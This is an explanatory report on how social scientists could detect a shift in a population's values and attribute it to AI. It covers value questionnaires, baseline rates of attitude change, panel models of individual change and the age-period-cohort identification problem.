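# Detecting changes in a population's values and attributing them to AI

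## What does it mean to say that AI has changed a population's values?

Social scientists have measured the values of whole populations for decades, mainly with questionnaires. The World Values Survey, an international research programme, has asked people in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and work since the early 1980s. In the past few years, hundreds of millions of people have begun to talk with AI systems built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce new text, and many more people read what these systems write. It is hard to determine whether this contact has changed what people consider important, because values were already changing before these systems existed and questionnaires measure them only roughly.

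Whether AI has changed a population's values matters partly because a few companies supply most of the systems. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reviews audits that find commercial models lean towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Any influence on users could therefore push a great many of them the same way. Another reason is the possibility, raised in the argument about gradual disempowerment, that people could lose control over their own culture in small steps, without ever deciding to give it up.

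### Values, norms and attitudes

A value is an abstract goal that a person treats as important across situations and ranks against other goals. For example, a woman whose father can no longer live alone may want to look after her family but also want independence and a career. How she ranks these goals will also show in what she does when a friend falls ill or an employer offers her a job abroad. A norm is a shared expectation about what people do or ought to do in a given situation. People in her town expect a daughter to take her father in, and this norm exists whether or not she agrees with it. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular object or issue, such as her poor opinion of the local nursing home.

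Attitudes, norms and values each require different evidence. One question about a nursing home will establish a person's attitude toward it, though the answer may change within a week if a newspaper reports a scandal there. To establish the norm, the researcher has to ask respondents what other people in town do and would think. Values are harder to measure because no single choice reveals them. Shalom Schwartz, the psychologist whose theory dominates the field, gives the example of churchgoing in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023). He writes that going to church may express tradition, conformity, security or benevolence, at the expense of pleasure, excitement and independence. Attendance figures cannot show which of these values motivated a particular churchgoer, so the researcher has to ask about several goals and compare the answers.

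People's perceptions of social norms can also change while their own attitudes stay the same, as happened in the United States after the Supreme Court ruled for same-sex marriage in June 2015. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* followed 1,063 people through five rounds of questions and found that they perceived more public support for gay marriage after the ruling. Their own attitudes did not change, according to Princeton SPIA's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017). (In a separate controlled experiment, the prospect of a favourable ruling changed both perceived norms and personal attitudes.) A pollster who asked people only for their own opinion would have missed the change in what they thought most Americans believed after the ruling. AI systems could plausibly have a similar effect if users take their answers as a guide to what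 most people think.

### Two ways of describing a population's values

Schwartz's theory arranges ten basic values in a circle. Adjacent values, such as achievement and power, are compatible. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, a person who pursues success will often have less to give to others. The ten values fall into four higher-order groups, which form two opposed pairs.

| Higher-order group | Opposed to | Basic values | A person in one of the questionnaire's portraits |
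|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Conservation | self-direction, stimulation | likes to think up new ideas and be original |
| Conservation | Openness to change | security, conformity, tradition | avoids anything that might be dangerous |
| Self-enhancement | Self-transcendence | power, achievement | wants a lot of money and expensive things |
| Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | universalism, benevolence | wants equal opportunities for everyone |

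Hedonism, the tenth value, lies between openness and self-enhancement, and researchers usually group it with openness. Schwartz reports the same basic structure in samples from 67 nations. A later version of the theory divides the circle into nineteen values and keeps the four groups.

Researchers usually measure values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them, on a six-point scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The descriptions never explicitly mention values. Schwartz chose this format because people with little schooling found it hard to rate abstract principles, whereas everyone compares themselves with others. The European Social Survey, which interviews representative samples across Europe, adopted a version with 21 descriptions that takes five or six minutes.

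Two properties of the questionnaire affect how well it tracks change. First, some people rate every portrait high and others rate every portrait low, though their priorities may be identical, so analysts commonly subtract each person's average rating from his or her scores. The corrected scores measure relative importance and sum to roughly zero. A rise in one group of values therefore forces a fall elsewhere, and "self-enhancement is up" can only mean "up relative to the rest". Second, scores for single values can be unreliable. When the survey's organisers tested the 21 portraits on 444 people in Britain and the Netherlands, the two items for tradition agreed poorly with each other (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.40, where 1 would be perfect consistency). The four higher-order groups, with four to six items each, reached 0.74 to 0.81, so they are safer to track over time.

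The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel started instead from the differences between countries. They used ten indicators from the World Values Survey: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, the acceptability of homosexuality and of abortion, national pride, and two short indices measuring "post-materialism" and autonomy. A statistical procedure called factor analysis finds which answers tend to vary together and condenses them into two scores per respondent. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' scores.

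One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values and, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), reflects how large a part religious doctrine plays in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how far people plan their lives free of obligations to kin. According to the item list in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), respondents score towards the survival end if they put security before self-expression, describe themselves as not very happy, think homosexuality is never justifiable, would not sign a petition and are wary of trusting people. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) reports that both dimensions reappeared when researchers repeated the analysis on later data with 23 more countries, so they are robust in at least that respect.

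By the definitions above, though, much of this is not a direct measure of values. A view of abortion is an attitude, signing a petition is an act, and happiness is a feeling. Schwartz calls it hazardous to infer basic values from such items, because any of several values may lie behind an answer. His own questionnaire measures values more directly, but the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions have a longer record and wider coverage, which matters a good deal for studying change over time.

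### How large is a shift?

Studies use different scales, so researchers express a shift as a fraction of the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around the average. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, 200 American adults wrote advice on other people's dilemmas and filled in parts of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the others read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers measured how much weight participants gave to personal values (openness and self-enhancement) over social ones (conservation and self-transcendence). In the group that moved most, this weight rose by 0.43 scale points more than it did among the readers. The SD was about 0.84 points before participants used the chatbots or read the text, so the difference was 0.43/0.84, or 0.51 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a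 shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the original group to above about 70% of it.

That effect was large but brief, and had shrunk to near zero by the next task. Rahman and colleagues distinguish the priorities active during a particular judgement, which respond to context, from a person's underlying hierarchy of values, which changes over years. Only a change in the hierarchy would be a change of values in the sense used here.

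A shift of a small fraction of a standard deviation (SD) can still matter when it applies to a whole population. Most single items in the European Social Survey's trial had an SD between 1.00 and 1.37 points. On an item with an SD of 1.2 points, a shift of 0.1 SD is 0.12 points. The average would move that much if 12 people in every 100 moved up one point and the other 88 gave the same answer as before.

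### Detection, attribution and the missing comparison

Climate scientists distinguish between detecting a change and attributing it to causes. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, uses "detection" to mean showing that a system has changed in some defined statistical sense, without giving a reason. "Attribution" means estimating how much each of several causes contributed, and with what confidence. The IPCC (2007) points out that detecting a change does not imply understanding its causes.

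For values, detection means showing that a population's values have changed by more than sampling and measurement error would produce. Attribution means showing how much of a detected change would not have happened without AI. This standard for detection is lower than the one in climate science, where a change has to stand out from the system's natural variability. A detected shift in values may therefore be no larger than the shifts that ordinarily occur.

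The causal effect of AI on a population's values is the difference between its values at a given date and what they would have been at that date without AI. Suppose that average openness to change rose from 4.30 in 2022 to 4.40 in 2026 on the six-point scale. If the average would have reached 4.36 without AI, AI raised it by 0.04. If it would have reached 4.45, AI lowered it by 0.05, even though the average rose over the period. Even if the average did not change, AI may have had an effect that another trend cancelled out.

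Nobody can observe the same population as it would have been without AI. Climate scientists have a similar problem. The Royal Statistical Society's *Climate change attribution of extreme events and trends* describes attribution as a comparison between the world and a scenario without human-induced warming. Climate scientists build that scenario from statistical and climate models, but social scientists have no model of society reliable enough for this. Experiments use a control group as the comparison, which works well for individuals over minutes or weeks. It works badly for a country over a decade, because people who never open a chatbot still read text that AI wrote and talk to people who use one.

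The effect attributed to AI also depends on what "without AI" means. The control group in Rahman and colleagues' experiment read AI-written text, so the 0.51 SD is the effect of conversation compared with reading. The figure might have been larger or smaller if the control group had no exposure to AI. For a population, "without AI" could mean a world without chatbots or one where chatbots express different values.

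### Three ways an average can move

A population's values change most obviously when individuals come to rank their goals differently. But the average can also shift without any individual's values changing, as old people die, young people come of age, and migrants arrive or leave. The World Values Survey describes much of the movement on its map this way, with the "descendants" of populations that grow richer and better educated becoming more secular and self-expressive. AI could also change a population's values this way if it influenced the young but not their elders.

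Most long-running surveys question new people each time. *Cultural values*, a study of self-reported health, uses the merged World and European Values Surveys, which include 506,268 respondents from almost 100 countries, each surveyed only once. Such data can show that a country's average changed. Analysts can also compare people born in the same years across surveys to estimate how much of the change came from generational turnover and how much from change within generations. But the data do not track individuals, so they cannot show which people changed.

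The remaining possibility is that people's answers change but their values don't. Inglehart's four-item index of materialism asks respondents to choose among goals for their country, one of which is "fighting rising prices". Schwartz cites work by Clarke and colleagues, who replaced this goal with "creating more jobs". The jobs version classified more people as materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices version did so when inflation was high. A researcher who took the answers at face value would have mistaken a change in the economy for a change in values. Even in a careful questionnaire, the choice of items affects the results. Rahman and colleagues divided the 57 portraits of the revised questionnaire into three blocks meant to be interchangeable, but in a preliminary study of 100 people, averages for the same value group differed between blocks by up to 0.37 points. This was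 close to the size of the effect they were looking for, so they varied the order of the blocks across participants and corrected for the difference.

Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018) reports that a widely used index drawn from the World Values Survey is not on the same scale in different countries, so equal scores need not mean equal values. Welzel and colleagues, who defend the index, argued in 2021 that the standard test for this produces failures as an arithmetical by-product whenever groups have very different averages on a scale with fixed ends. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* objects that their argument overlooks statistical methods made for ordered answer categories. The defenders stood by their position in a rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*. This dispute is about comparing countries.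 When one country is surveyed twice a few years apart, the two averages are close, so the defenders' objection should mostly not apply, and there is little reason to skip the test.

### What a full case needs

To show that AI has changed a population's values, one would need to establish that the values changed, that the population was exposed to AI, that the exposure and the change are linked, and that no other explanation is better.

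The measured change must be larger than survey error and reflect a shift in people's values, not just in how they answer survey questions. Exposure means how much AI output people have encountered, directly or through others, and of what kind, and this exposure must come before the shift. The case that exposure caused the shift is stronger if more exposed people shifted further, and if experiments show AI output moving individuals in the same direction for long enough to add up to a population-wide change. Rahman and colleagues' result supports this causal claim only weakly because the effect faded within one session.

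The hardest part of attributing a change in values to AI is ruling out other causes. Inflation, war, social media and generational turnover all affect the same people in the same years. AI users may also have had different values before they started using it. Schwartz notes that people who value stimulation adopt innovations such as the internet more readily, while people who value conformity, tradition and security are slower to do so. If AI follows that pattern, a survey will find its users more open to change than non-users even if no conversation with a chatbot has changed anyone's values.

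## How fast do values change without AI?

Surveys recorded large changes in what people approve of long before people used chatbots. American opinion has hardly changed in fifty years on some questions, while on others the majority view reversed within a generation. An effect of AI would have to be distinguishable from change at these earlier rates.

### Slow and fast cases

One of the longest records comes from an American survey that has interviewed samples of adults since 1972. It asks, among much else, whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. In the yearly counts in the General Social Survey's *homosex*, 11% of those who gave an opinion chose "not wrong at all" in 1973 and 13% did so in 1990, a rise of about 0.1 percentage points a year. By 2018 the share had reached 57%, a rise of about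 1.6 points a year. (These are raw counts, without the weights that correct for who ended up in the sample.)

Answers to other questions about sex changed more slowly. *Sexual morality*, an analysis of the same survey up to 2024, finds that nearly everyone thinks extramarital sex is wrong and that this has barely changed since the 1970s. Opposition to premarital sex fell from about 47% to about 20%, or half a percentage point a year.

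Comparing these figures with changes on a values questionnaire requires converting them into standard deviations (SDs). The SD of a yes-or-no answer is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who say yes. That is 0.50 when opinion is evenly split and 0.46 when 30% say yes. A change of 1.6 points a year is therefore about 0.03 SD a year, or closer to 0.04 if one scores the four answers from 1 to 4 instead of reducing them to yes or no. The decline in opposition to premarital sex is about 0.01 SD a year.

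Opinion can also reverse suddenly. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who find gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 64% in one year, a drop of about 0.15 SD. Part of that drop may be sampling error, since the yearly figures in Gallup (2025) changed by two to four points every year from 2016 to 2022, including one fall. But the share has not recovered, and was 62% in 2026. Democrats' views have hardly changed since 2022, and most of the decline has been among Republicans, at a time when conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programmes.

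All of these questions measure attitudes. For values themselves, the best long record of the same people comes from the Netherlands. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 people aged 16 to 84 through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020 and estimated a yearly rate of change for nine of Schwartz's values in each generation. Among Millennials, the youngest group, the importance of stimulation fell by about 0.05 scale points a year and that of security rose by 0.03. Each is roughly 0.06 SD a year. Among Baby-boomers no value moved faster than about 0.03 SD a year, and conformity and achievement were stable in every generation. (These rates are for women without higher education, the baseline group in the statistical model, and men's differ only slightly. The SD here leaves out measurement error, so the rates would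 be somewhat lower on raw scores.)

| What changed | Years | Change per year | In SD per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: extramarital sex is wrong | 1972–2024 | almost none | almost none | *Sexual morality* |
| US: premarital sex is wrong | 1972–2024 | −0.5 points | −0.01 | *Sexual morality* |
| US: same-sex relations are not wrong at all | 1973–1990 | +0.1 points | under +0.01 | General Social Survey |
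| US: same-sex relations are not wrong at all | 1990–2018 | +1.6 points | +0.03 | General Social Survey |
| US: gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | 2022–2023 | −7 points | −0.15 | Gallup |
| Netherlands: importance of stimulation, Baby-boomers | 2008–2020 | −0.01 scale points | −0.02 | Leijen and colleagues |
| Netherlands: importance of stimulation, Millennials | 2008–2020 | −0.05 scale points | −0.06 | Leijen and colleagues |

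The Millennials' figure is the fastest sustained rate in the table, but Dutch society as a whole may not have changed that fast. If people in every generation value excitement less as they leave their twenties, new twenty-year-olds replace them and the national average stays the same. Distinguishing the effects of ageing from those of generation and date is a separate problem.

### Two models of individual change

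Whether AI could quickly change a population's values depends on how readily adults change their values. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two models of a person who answers the same question every two years.

In the active updating model, she starts from her last answer and adds whatever has influenced her since:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

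Here yₜ is her answer at survey t and vₜ is the new influence. If a colleague talks her round in 2010, that becomes her starting point in 2012 and the influence carries forward into every later answer. In the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed tendency U, which she acquired before the surveys began:

yₜ = U + vₜ

The colleague may still sway her answer in 2010, but by 2012 that influence has gone and she answers from U again.

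Three surveys are enough to tell the models apart. Suppose she answers 2 and then 4 on a five-point scale. If she updates, the best guess for her third answer is 4. If she is settled, both answers are equally good evidence of her fixed tendency, so the best guess is their average, 3. Kiley and Vaisey put both predictions into one equation:

E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

E(y₃) is the expected third answer and α is a constant. β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and would be zero if people answered at random. φ (phi) is the second answer's share of that predictive power. When φ is 0.5, an answer from four years ago is as informative as one from two years ago, as the settled model implies. When φ is 1, the older answer adds no information beyond the newer one, as in the updating model.

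Kiley and Vaisey estimated φ for 183 questions from the General Social Survey's panels of 2006 to 2014, which interviewed the same adults three times over four years. Most estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40% of the questions showed no evidence of updating. One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Its φ was 0.62, higher than for three-quarters of the questions. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all of those changes were temporary, about half of the 257 (129 people) would have repeated the new answer in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, under 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. This count is arguably too low. If everyone who had changed for good kept the new answer, and half of the rest repeated it by chance, 147 repeats would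 imply 37 lasting changes, which is still only 1.6% of the sample.

The Dutch data support the same conclusion about values. Leijen and colleagues found that people's scores on a value correlated at about 0.53 from one survey to the next and at 0.44 across the whole twelve years. If lasting changes had caused all the instability between surveys, they would have compounded over the six intervals and left a correlation of only about 0.02. Most of the instability must therefore have come from measurement error or passing moods.

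*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) repeated the comparison with a stricter method. It fitted versions of each model to the averages, spreads and correlations of all three surveys, rather than predicting only the third answer. It also analysed the three panels separately, which turned the 183 questions into 536 data sets. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it, so changes in the answer should last.

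### What the short panels leave open

φ cannot detect a shift that moves all Americans the same distance in the same direction, as an AI system that influenced everyone alike would. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that the constant α would absorb such a shift and leave φ unchanged. The later paper partly addresses this limitation. A model with no updating and the same average in every survey fitted 83% of its data sets acceptably, so there was little sign of a common shift on most questions between 2006 and 2014.

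Neither method can show how many people make durable changes. Vaisey and Kiley count a question as updating if there is meaningful evidence that anyone in the sample made a durable change, and they note that a few cases can change the result. Measurement error also pulls φ towards 0.5, because it looks the same as temporary change.

People whose answers stay settled over four years can still change. The same studies found lasting change where circumstances had changed a great deal. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed some updating in a period when Barack Obama and other leading Democrats endorsed same-sex marriage. For confidence in the executive branch, φ reached 0.95 in the one panel where the presidency changed hands between the first and second interviews. Vaisey and Kiley conclude that the circumstances that produce durable change seem rare and are mostly major public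 events. The arrival of AI could be such an event.

### Longer panels and life events

Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, argues that short panels had made adults look more stable than they are. Lersch analysed 428 measures from six long-running panels in Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States, and allowed each person to follow a separate straight-line trend over time. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, report that 297 of these measures best fitted this gradual, lasting change, 112 best fitted the settled model, and none best fitted the updating model. Yet people changed by only about 0.07 SD in ten years on average.

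These studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Lersch shows that most attitudes and values change during adulthood, and Kiley and Vaisey show that they change little over a few years. Edelmann and colleagues, who include Kiley and Vaisey, pooled the two sets of data and estimated how much of the systematic variation in people's answers came from change during the study rather than from differences that existed when it began. Change accounted for 9% of this variation for the median question and no more than 26% for any question. A panel covers only part of a person's life, so these figures understate the contribution of change over a whole adulthood.

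Much of the change occurs in younger adults. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German panels that followed people from their twenties into their forties, one of peace activists and one representative of the population. Values kept changing up to about age 40, though more slowly than in adolescence. The American data showed no evidence of updating after age 30 on whether people call themselves liberal or conservative.

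Some events can move people's values further. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* lists studies that found changes in values after a diagnosis of serious illness, the 2006 war in Lebanon, migration, the attacks of September 11 and a military mission in Afghanistan. Education also affects values. Edelmann and colleagues cite Broćić and Miles's estimate that a graduate degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences shifts a person's moral relativism by about 0.2 SD compared with having no degree.

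These findings are consistent with slow-moving averages because few people go through any one such event in a given year. If 5% of adults had an experience that moved them all 0.2 SD in the same direction, the population's average would move by 0.01 SD. AI could have a larger effect on the average because it reaches a large part of the population at once. If half of all adults used it and each user moved by the same 0.2 SD, the average would move by 0.1 SD. However, talking to a chatbot may not have as lasting an effect as years of graduate study.

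### Generational replacement

When only generational turnover moves a population's average, the yearly change is the share of adults replaced multiplied by the difference between the newcomers and the people they replace. If 2% of adults are replaced each year and the two groups differ by 0.5 SD, the average moves by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 SD a year, or 0.05 SD in five years and 0.1 SD in ten.

American views of premarital sex changed at about this pace, and mostly in this way. *Sexual morality* estimates that more than 70% of people born in 1900 thought it was wrong, compared with close to 10% of those born in the 2000s. With birth year held constant, the estimated share varied by only about 8 points between the highest and lowest survey years.

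The same arithmetic limits how fast generational replacement alone can change attitudes. With 2% of adults replaced each year, a rise of 1.6 points a year in the acceptance of same-sex relations would require newcomers to be 80 points more accepting than the people they replaced. A gap that wide is implausible over nearly three decades, so many living adults must have changed their minds. Kiley and Vaisey reach the same conclusion about gay marriage from their panels, where answers showed a high level of updating. Support for legalising marijuana also rose in those years, but there they found little updating and attributed most of the rise to generational replacement.

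Generational replacement is visible outside surveys too. In *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022) examined 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. They compared how well authors' birth years and books' publication years explained changes in the writing. Birth year was the better explanation for 54.7% of the variance that time explained, so the "most" in the title is a narrow majority. Writers changed over their careers, but the pace fell steeply with age. If AI affects young writers most, its influence on published fiction may take decades to appear in full.

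### How large an AI effect would stand out

On questions where opinion changes slowly, the usual pace is about 0.01 SD a year or less, or up to about 0.04 SD between 2022 and 2026. If AI added another 0.01 SD a year, it would double that pace, but the change after four years would still be tiny and hard to distinguish from the effect of a slightly wider gap between generations. An effect of 0.1 SD over the same four years would be two and a half times what replacement produces in the example above. It would stand out in the fifty-year record on a question such as extramarital sex, but on the morality of gay relations it would be smaller than the drop in a single year, and few people would think to attribute it to AI.

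How suddenly a change happens matters as much as its size. Generations turn over at a steady rate, so generational replacement cannot produce an abrupt break in a trend. If a value had been stable for decades and people over 30 then moved by 0.1 SD within two or three years, something that happened in those years would have to be responsible, such as AI, a war or an election. An effect confined to the young would be far harder to see. If AI shifted everyone who came of age by 0.2 SD and did not affect older people, the national average would move by 0.004 SD a year. To detect that shift, researchers would have to compare successive groups of young adults.

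An effect could also be real but temporary. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured after a conversation with a chatbot had almost disappeared by the next task, which is consistent with the settled model. In that model, temporary influences cancel out over time because they push a person in different directions. But a chatbot that someone consults every day might push in the same direction for years. The average would then stay shifted for as long as people kept using it, even if nobody's underlying disposition had changed.

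The best questions for detecting AI's influence are those on which opinion is normally stable. In the American panels, these were questions about social trust, gender roles and civil liberties, where the settled model fitted 86% to 91% of the data sets. In the Dutch panel, they were questions about conformity and achievement. But adults may hold these views steadily because they are hard to influence, in which case AI would have trouble changing them too. People change their opinions more readily on matters such as gay rights or confidence in the government, but political events regularly cause swings in these opinions as large as any that AI is likely to produce.

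## Can a change of the AI years be told apart from ageing and generational replacement?

A population's average can change between two surveys because people's values shift as they age (they may come to care more about security, for example), because an event such as a recession affects everyone alive that year, or because younger generations replace older ones. Demographers call these age, period and cohort effects, a cohort being the people born in the same year or span of years. AI could cause a period effect, a cohort effect or both, so a researcher would want to know how much of a trend comes from each of the three. Survey data can't fully separate them, however large the sample.

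### Why the trends cannot be separated

A person's year of birth and age add up to the year of the survey:

period = cohort + age

Someone born in 1986 turns 40 in 2026. Any two of these numbers fix the third, so a researcher can never compare people who differ in only one of them. Suppose that each has a steady effect on how much people value openness to change:

openness = μ + α × age + π × period + γ × cohort

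Here μ is a constant, α is the change with each year of age, π the change with each calendar year, and γ the change with each later year of birth. Now add any number k to α and γ, and subtract it from π. The prediction becomes

μ + (α + k) × age + (π − k) × period + (γ + k) × cohort
= μ + α × age + π × period + γ × cohort + k × (age + cohort − period)

Since age + cohort − period is zero for everyone, the last term is zero and the predictions are the same for any value of k. Two researchers could therefore disagree about why a value changed and still fit the data equally well. Fosse and Winship (2019) point out in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects* that a larger sample does not help, because sampling error does not cause the problem.

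The averages below are invented. They give openness on a six-point scale.

| Age | 2006 survey | 2016 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

If the change is generational, nobody changes during adulthood, and each cohort is 0.1 points more open than the one born ten years earlier. People born in 1986 scored 4.4 at age 20 and still score 4.4 at 40, while people born in 2006 score 4.6 at 20. Per decade, α = 0, π = 0 and γ = 0.1.

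On a period account, all cohorts are alike. People lose 0.1 points of openness with each decade of age, but events since 2006 have raised everyone's openness by 0.1 points a decade. People born in 1986 have lost 0.2 points through ageing and gained 0.2 from events, which again leaves them at 4.4. Per decade, α = −0.1, π = 0.1 and γ = 0, which is the generational account with k = −0.1.

Both accounts reproduce all nine averages, but they have opposite implications for attribution. Under the generational account, nothing that happened between 2006 and 2026 changed any adult's openness, whereas under the period account, something in those years kept everyone from becoming less open as they aged.

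Following the same people does not separate ageing from events, because a panel measures the sum of their effects, α + π. The people born in 1986 may have stayed the same, or ageing and events may have had opposite effects on them that cancelled out. The fall in the importance Dutch Millennials give to stimulation is also a sum of the two effects. A single survey measures α − γ, because its older respondents also belong to earlier cohorts.

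### What surveys can still establish

The ambiguity affects only straight-line trends, because changing k tilts the three lines but cannot bend them. Suppose the 2026 averages had been 0.1 points higher at every age, at 4.7, 4.6 and 4.5. No combination of steady ageing and steady generational change would fit those averages, and the researcher could conclude that the period trend was 0.1 points per decade higher after 2016 than before. She still could not tell whether it had gone from 0 to 0.1, from −0.1 to 0, or from 0.1 to 0.2.

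To detect a change in the AI years, it may be enough to measure the size of the bend. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019), a review, notes that a forecast that extends the straight lines is the same for every k. A researcher could fit a model to surveys up to 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, project it to 2026 and compare the projection with the new results. She would not need to know whether the earlier trend came from ageing, events or generations, but she would have to assume that it would otherwise have continued.

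Bends can also be artefacts of how the data are grouped. If a survey runs every two years and the analyst groups respondents into ten-year age bands, the unequal intervals create a second identification problem that affects the curves, according to *Using smoothing splines to resolve the curvature identifiability problem in age-period-cohort models* (2021). Fosse and Winship warn that spurious cycles can appear in such data. The analyst can avoid this by using age bands as wide as the gap between surveys.

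### What the usual remedies assume

Researchers have proposed many ways to get a single answer, and each amounts to choosing a value of k. The most common, according to Fosse and Winship, is to leave out one of the three variables. In the invented table, leaving out cohort produces the period account, and leaving out age or period produces the generational one. Analysts can partly check the assumption that the omitted variable has no effect by testing whether its trend has any bends. But finding no bends does not show that the straight-line trend is zero, and in the table the test would find none for any of the three variables.

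Analysts can instead assume that two neighbouring groups are the same, which looks less drastic but still determines all three trends. One well-known study of tuberculosis assumed equal age effects at 5–9 and 10–14. In the table, assuming that ageing makes no difference between 20 and 30 sets α to zero and gives the generational account. Assuming no difference between people born in 1996 and in 2006 sets γ to zero and gives the period account. Both assumptions fit the data equally well.

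From all the combinations of effects that fit the data equally well, the intrinsic estimator picks the one whose squared effects have the smallest sum. A simple version of this rule, applied to the table's three ages, three surveys and five birth years, would give −0.07 points a decade to ageing, 0.07 to period and 0.03 to cohort. The cohort trend comes out small because the birth years span forty years, while the ages and surveys each span twenty, so the same slope adds more to the sum of squares when it is assigned to cohort. These spans come from the table's layout and have no bearing on why people's values changed.

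*The Intrinsic Estimator for Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* (2008) supported the method with a real example and a simulation. The sociologist Liying Luo replied in *Assessing Validity and Application Scope of the Intrinsic Estimator Approach* (2013) that the estimator's hidden assumption depends on the number of categories and is almost impossible to verify, so the method "cannot and should not be used" to estimate age, period and cohort effects. Luo, Hodges and colleagues added in *The Sensitivity of the Intrinsic Estimator to Coding Schemes* (2014) that the results are highly sensitive to how the analyst codes the categories.

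Two of the method's proponents, Yang and Land (2013), answered that they had never called it a "magic bullet" and had been clear about when a model with all three effects is appropriate. Fosse and Winship quote a statement from Yang and Land's book that the estimator is not meant to recover the unidentifiable coefficients. That may be a fair defence of the method, but those coefficients are needed to tell whether the AI years changed people's values. Held and Riebler (2013), in *Comment on “Assessing Validity and Application Scope of the Intrinsic Estimator Approach”*, call it a misconception that the problem is a shortcoming of current statistical methods, which implies that a better algorithm would not remove it.

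Hierarchical models treat the period and cohort effects as random draws from bell curves centred on zero, which pulls the estimates towards zero. Fosse and Winship report that this typically leaves the cohort trend at or near zero, again apparently because there are more cohorts than periods. They fitted such a model to American data on party affiliation, trust in other people and vocabulary, and each time the cohort effects fluctuated around a flat line. In the invented table, a flat cohort trend leads to the period account, so a researcher who used this model on a population changing only through generational replacement could conclude that recent events had changed everybody. Both techniques are still in use, and *Trends in the prevalence of anorexia nervosa among individuals under 45 years* presents them as ways to deal with the overlap between age, period and cohort.

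### Bounds instead of a single answer

Fosse and Winship propose to look for a range of answers. The researcher starts from the two sums that the data do establish, which they call θ₁ and θ₂:

θ₁ = α + π
θ₂ = π + γ

In the invented table, θ₁ is 0 and θ₂ is 0.1 points a decade. Suppose research on ageing justifies assuming that openness does not rise as people get older, and falls by at most 0.05 points a decade. Then α lies between −0.05 and 0. Since π = θ₁ − α, the period trend lies between 0 and 0.05. Since γ = θ₂ − π, the cohort trend lies between 0.05 and 0.1. At any given age, events therefore explain at most half of the rise over time, and generational differences explain at least half. This rules out the pure period account, which requires α = −0.1.

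Bends can narrow the range further. In one of Fosse and Winship's simulated examples, the age pattern with its straight-line trend removed drops by 2 units between two neighbouring age groups. If we assume on theoretical grounds that the outcome never falls with age, the age trend must be at least 2 units per group to offset that drop. θ₁ in this example is also 2, so the period trend cannot be positive.

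Their analysis of arrests for homicide among American men shows how much the answer can depend on one extra assumption. They first assumed that arrests rise with age until 20–24 and fall after that. This put the period trend between about −3.2 and −0.3 in the model's units, so it was downward, but the cohort trend could be anything from −1.5 to 1.4. They then also assumed that the period effect did not fall continuously between the early 1980s and the early 1990s, when crack cocaine was spreading. This narrowed the cohort trend to between −1.5 and −0.7. Their conclusion that differences between cohorts were the main reason for the decline in crime therefore depends on this second assumption.

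Fosse and Winship acknowledge that such assumptions cannot be verified from the data, and that the bounds will be too narrow if analysts ignore sampling error. Assumptions about ageing are also harder to justify for values than for crime. Criminologists have biological and social reasons to expect crime to peak in early adulthood, but much of the evidence on how values change with age comes from surveys that also can't clearly separate ageing from events and generational replacement. The best support for an assumption about ageing would be evidence that people's values changed in the same way as they aged in many countries and decades, since events are unlikely to have pushed them in the same direction every time.

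### What an AI effect would look like

If AI shifted the values of people of all ages by the same amount after 2022, the shift would be a period effect. Every age group would depart from its earlier trend at about the same time, and the national average would immediately shift by the full amount. That sudden break would distinguish the shift from ageing and generational replacement, but not from the effects of other events in the same years.

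If AI affected only the values of people who grow up with chatbots, the result would be a cohort effect, and older people's values would continue on their earlier trends. With a difference of 0.2 SD between cohorts, the national average would move by 0.004 SD a year, as calculated earlier, and would take twenty-five years to move by 0.1 SD.
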